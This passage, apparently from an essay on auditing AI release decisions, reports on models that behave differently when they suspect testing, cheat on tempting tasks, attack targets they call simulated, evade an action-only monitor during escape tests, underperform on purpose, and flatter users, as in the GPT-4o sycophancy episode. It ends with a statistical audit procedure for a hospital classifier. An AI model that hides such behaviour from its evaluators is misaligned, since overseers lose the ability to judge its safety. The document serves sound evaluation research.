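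凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one set of tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

A team might try to correct for this by giving more weight to runs where the model didn't seem to suspect a test. If only 4% of runs were like this, an audit of 300 would have 12. Even if the model failed in none of those 12, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 22%. The tasks in those runs might also be unusual, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. If it suspects every test and no real task, weighting can't correct the result, because the audit contains no examples of the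 model's normal behaviour.

Test awareness can also distort a comparison between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Claude models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Telling the models in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This doubled the newer model's lead from 23 points to 46. A hypothetical third model that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would look better than Fable 5.2 without the line and worse with it. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

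Even when a developer measures a model's awareness of being tested, the effect on the model's behaviour is often unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found this awareness shaped some choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can adjust the audit result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the hacking incident, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

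Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model often justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated, but these justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

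A team can check for some of this by running each candidate with and without a line that mentions testing. About 25 runs of each kind would usually reveal a change as large as the one in Fable 5.2. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because the model may have detected signs of a test in both conditions. Tasks taken from real use are probably better for an audit than invented ones, because they contain fewer such signs.

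The labels can also become less reliable. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A team that ranked candidates by the number of alarms could therefore prefer a model because its failures are harder to detect.

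### What laboratories have based release decisions on

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a bad choice between two versions of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an update that turned out to be sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

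Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' positive response. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

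More user votes would probably not have helped, because people may prefer a reply that flatters them. A small expert review could have been enough. Suppose the update was sycophantic in 30% of conversations about personal decisions and the old version in 10%. Experts reading about 46 conversations from each would have had 80% power to detect the difference. They would first have needed to decide to check for sycophancy, and the testers' unease was a good reason to do so.

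OpenAI also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together, so labels from tests of the separate changes can't replace an audit of the final version. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

Later release documents draw on more kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, considers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against capability thresholds and includes testing by outside groups. It also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that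 deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities would seem safer than it is, because low scores keep a model below the thresholds.

These documents assess one model against limits instead of ranking several release candidates. That seems a sensible priority for severe harms, since even the safest candidate may be too dangerous to release.

### A procedure for a small audit

Suppose the hospital already uses classifier B and is considering A as a replacement. Its worst fear is a missed collapsed lung, and it can afford about 200 labels. It could proceed as follows:

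1. **Set the rules before labelling.** The hospital decides that a classifier must miss fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs. It also decides which groups of patients matter, and whether the average or the worst group counts if they favour different classifiers.
2. **Screen on the threshold.** It runs both classifiers on a random sample of 93 recent X-rays from patients with a confirmed collapsed lung, and rejects a classifier that misses more than one. A classifier that misses 5% has a 5% chance of passing, and one that misses 1% has a 76% chance.
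3. **Rank the survivors.** The expert labels 60 X-rays on which A and B disagree, in random order. A must win at least 37 to replace B. If the two are equally good, this happens less than 5% of the time. If A wins two thirds of disagreements on average, it happens about 83% of the time.
4. **Keep some labels random.** The expert also labels 50 X-rays drawn at random from the whole pool. These can reveal mistakes that both classifiers make and that nobody thought to look for. If a kind of mistake affects 6% of images, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one.
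5. **Keep the current model if the evidence is inconclusive.** B stays if A fails the screen or wins fewer than 37 disagreements. It also stays while the hospital investigates any serious surprise in the random sample. If B fails the screen too, the doctors go back to reading X-rays without a classifier.

With more candidates, the screen has to be stricter. If ten classifiers each miss 5% of collapsed lungs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. To lower that chance to about 5%, the hospital could use 104 confirmed cases and allow no misses. However, a classifier that misses only 1% would then pass only about 35% of the time.

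The reason to prefer the current model, B, is its record. If B has read 10,000 X-rays without a serious failure, the upper bound on its serious failure rate is 0.03%. For a new model with no serious failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is 1%, more than 30 times as high. This advantage depends on staff noticing the failures. If they notice only one in ten, B's bound rises to 0.3%, and if nobody checks, its record provides very little evidence that it is safe.

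Even if A really is five points more accurate, the hospital will still keep B about 17% of the time because A gets fewer than 37 wins. The hospital can reduce that risk by planning a larger sample from the start, or by using an e-process, which lets it continue labelling after an inconclusive result.
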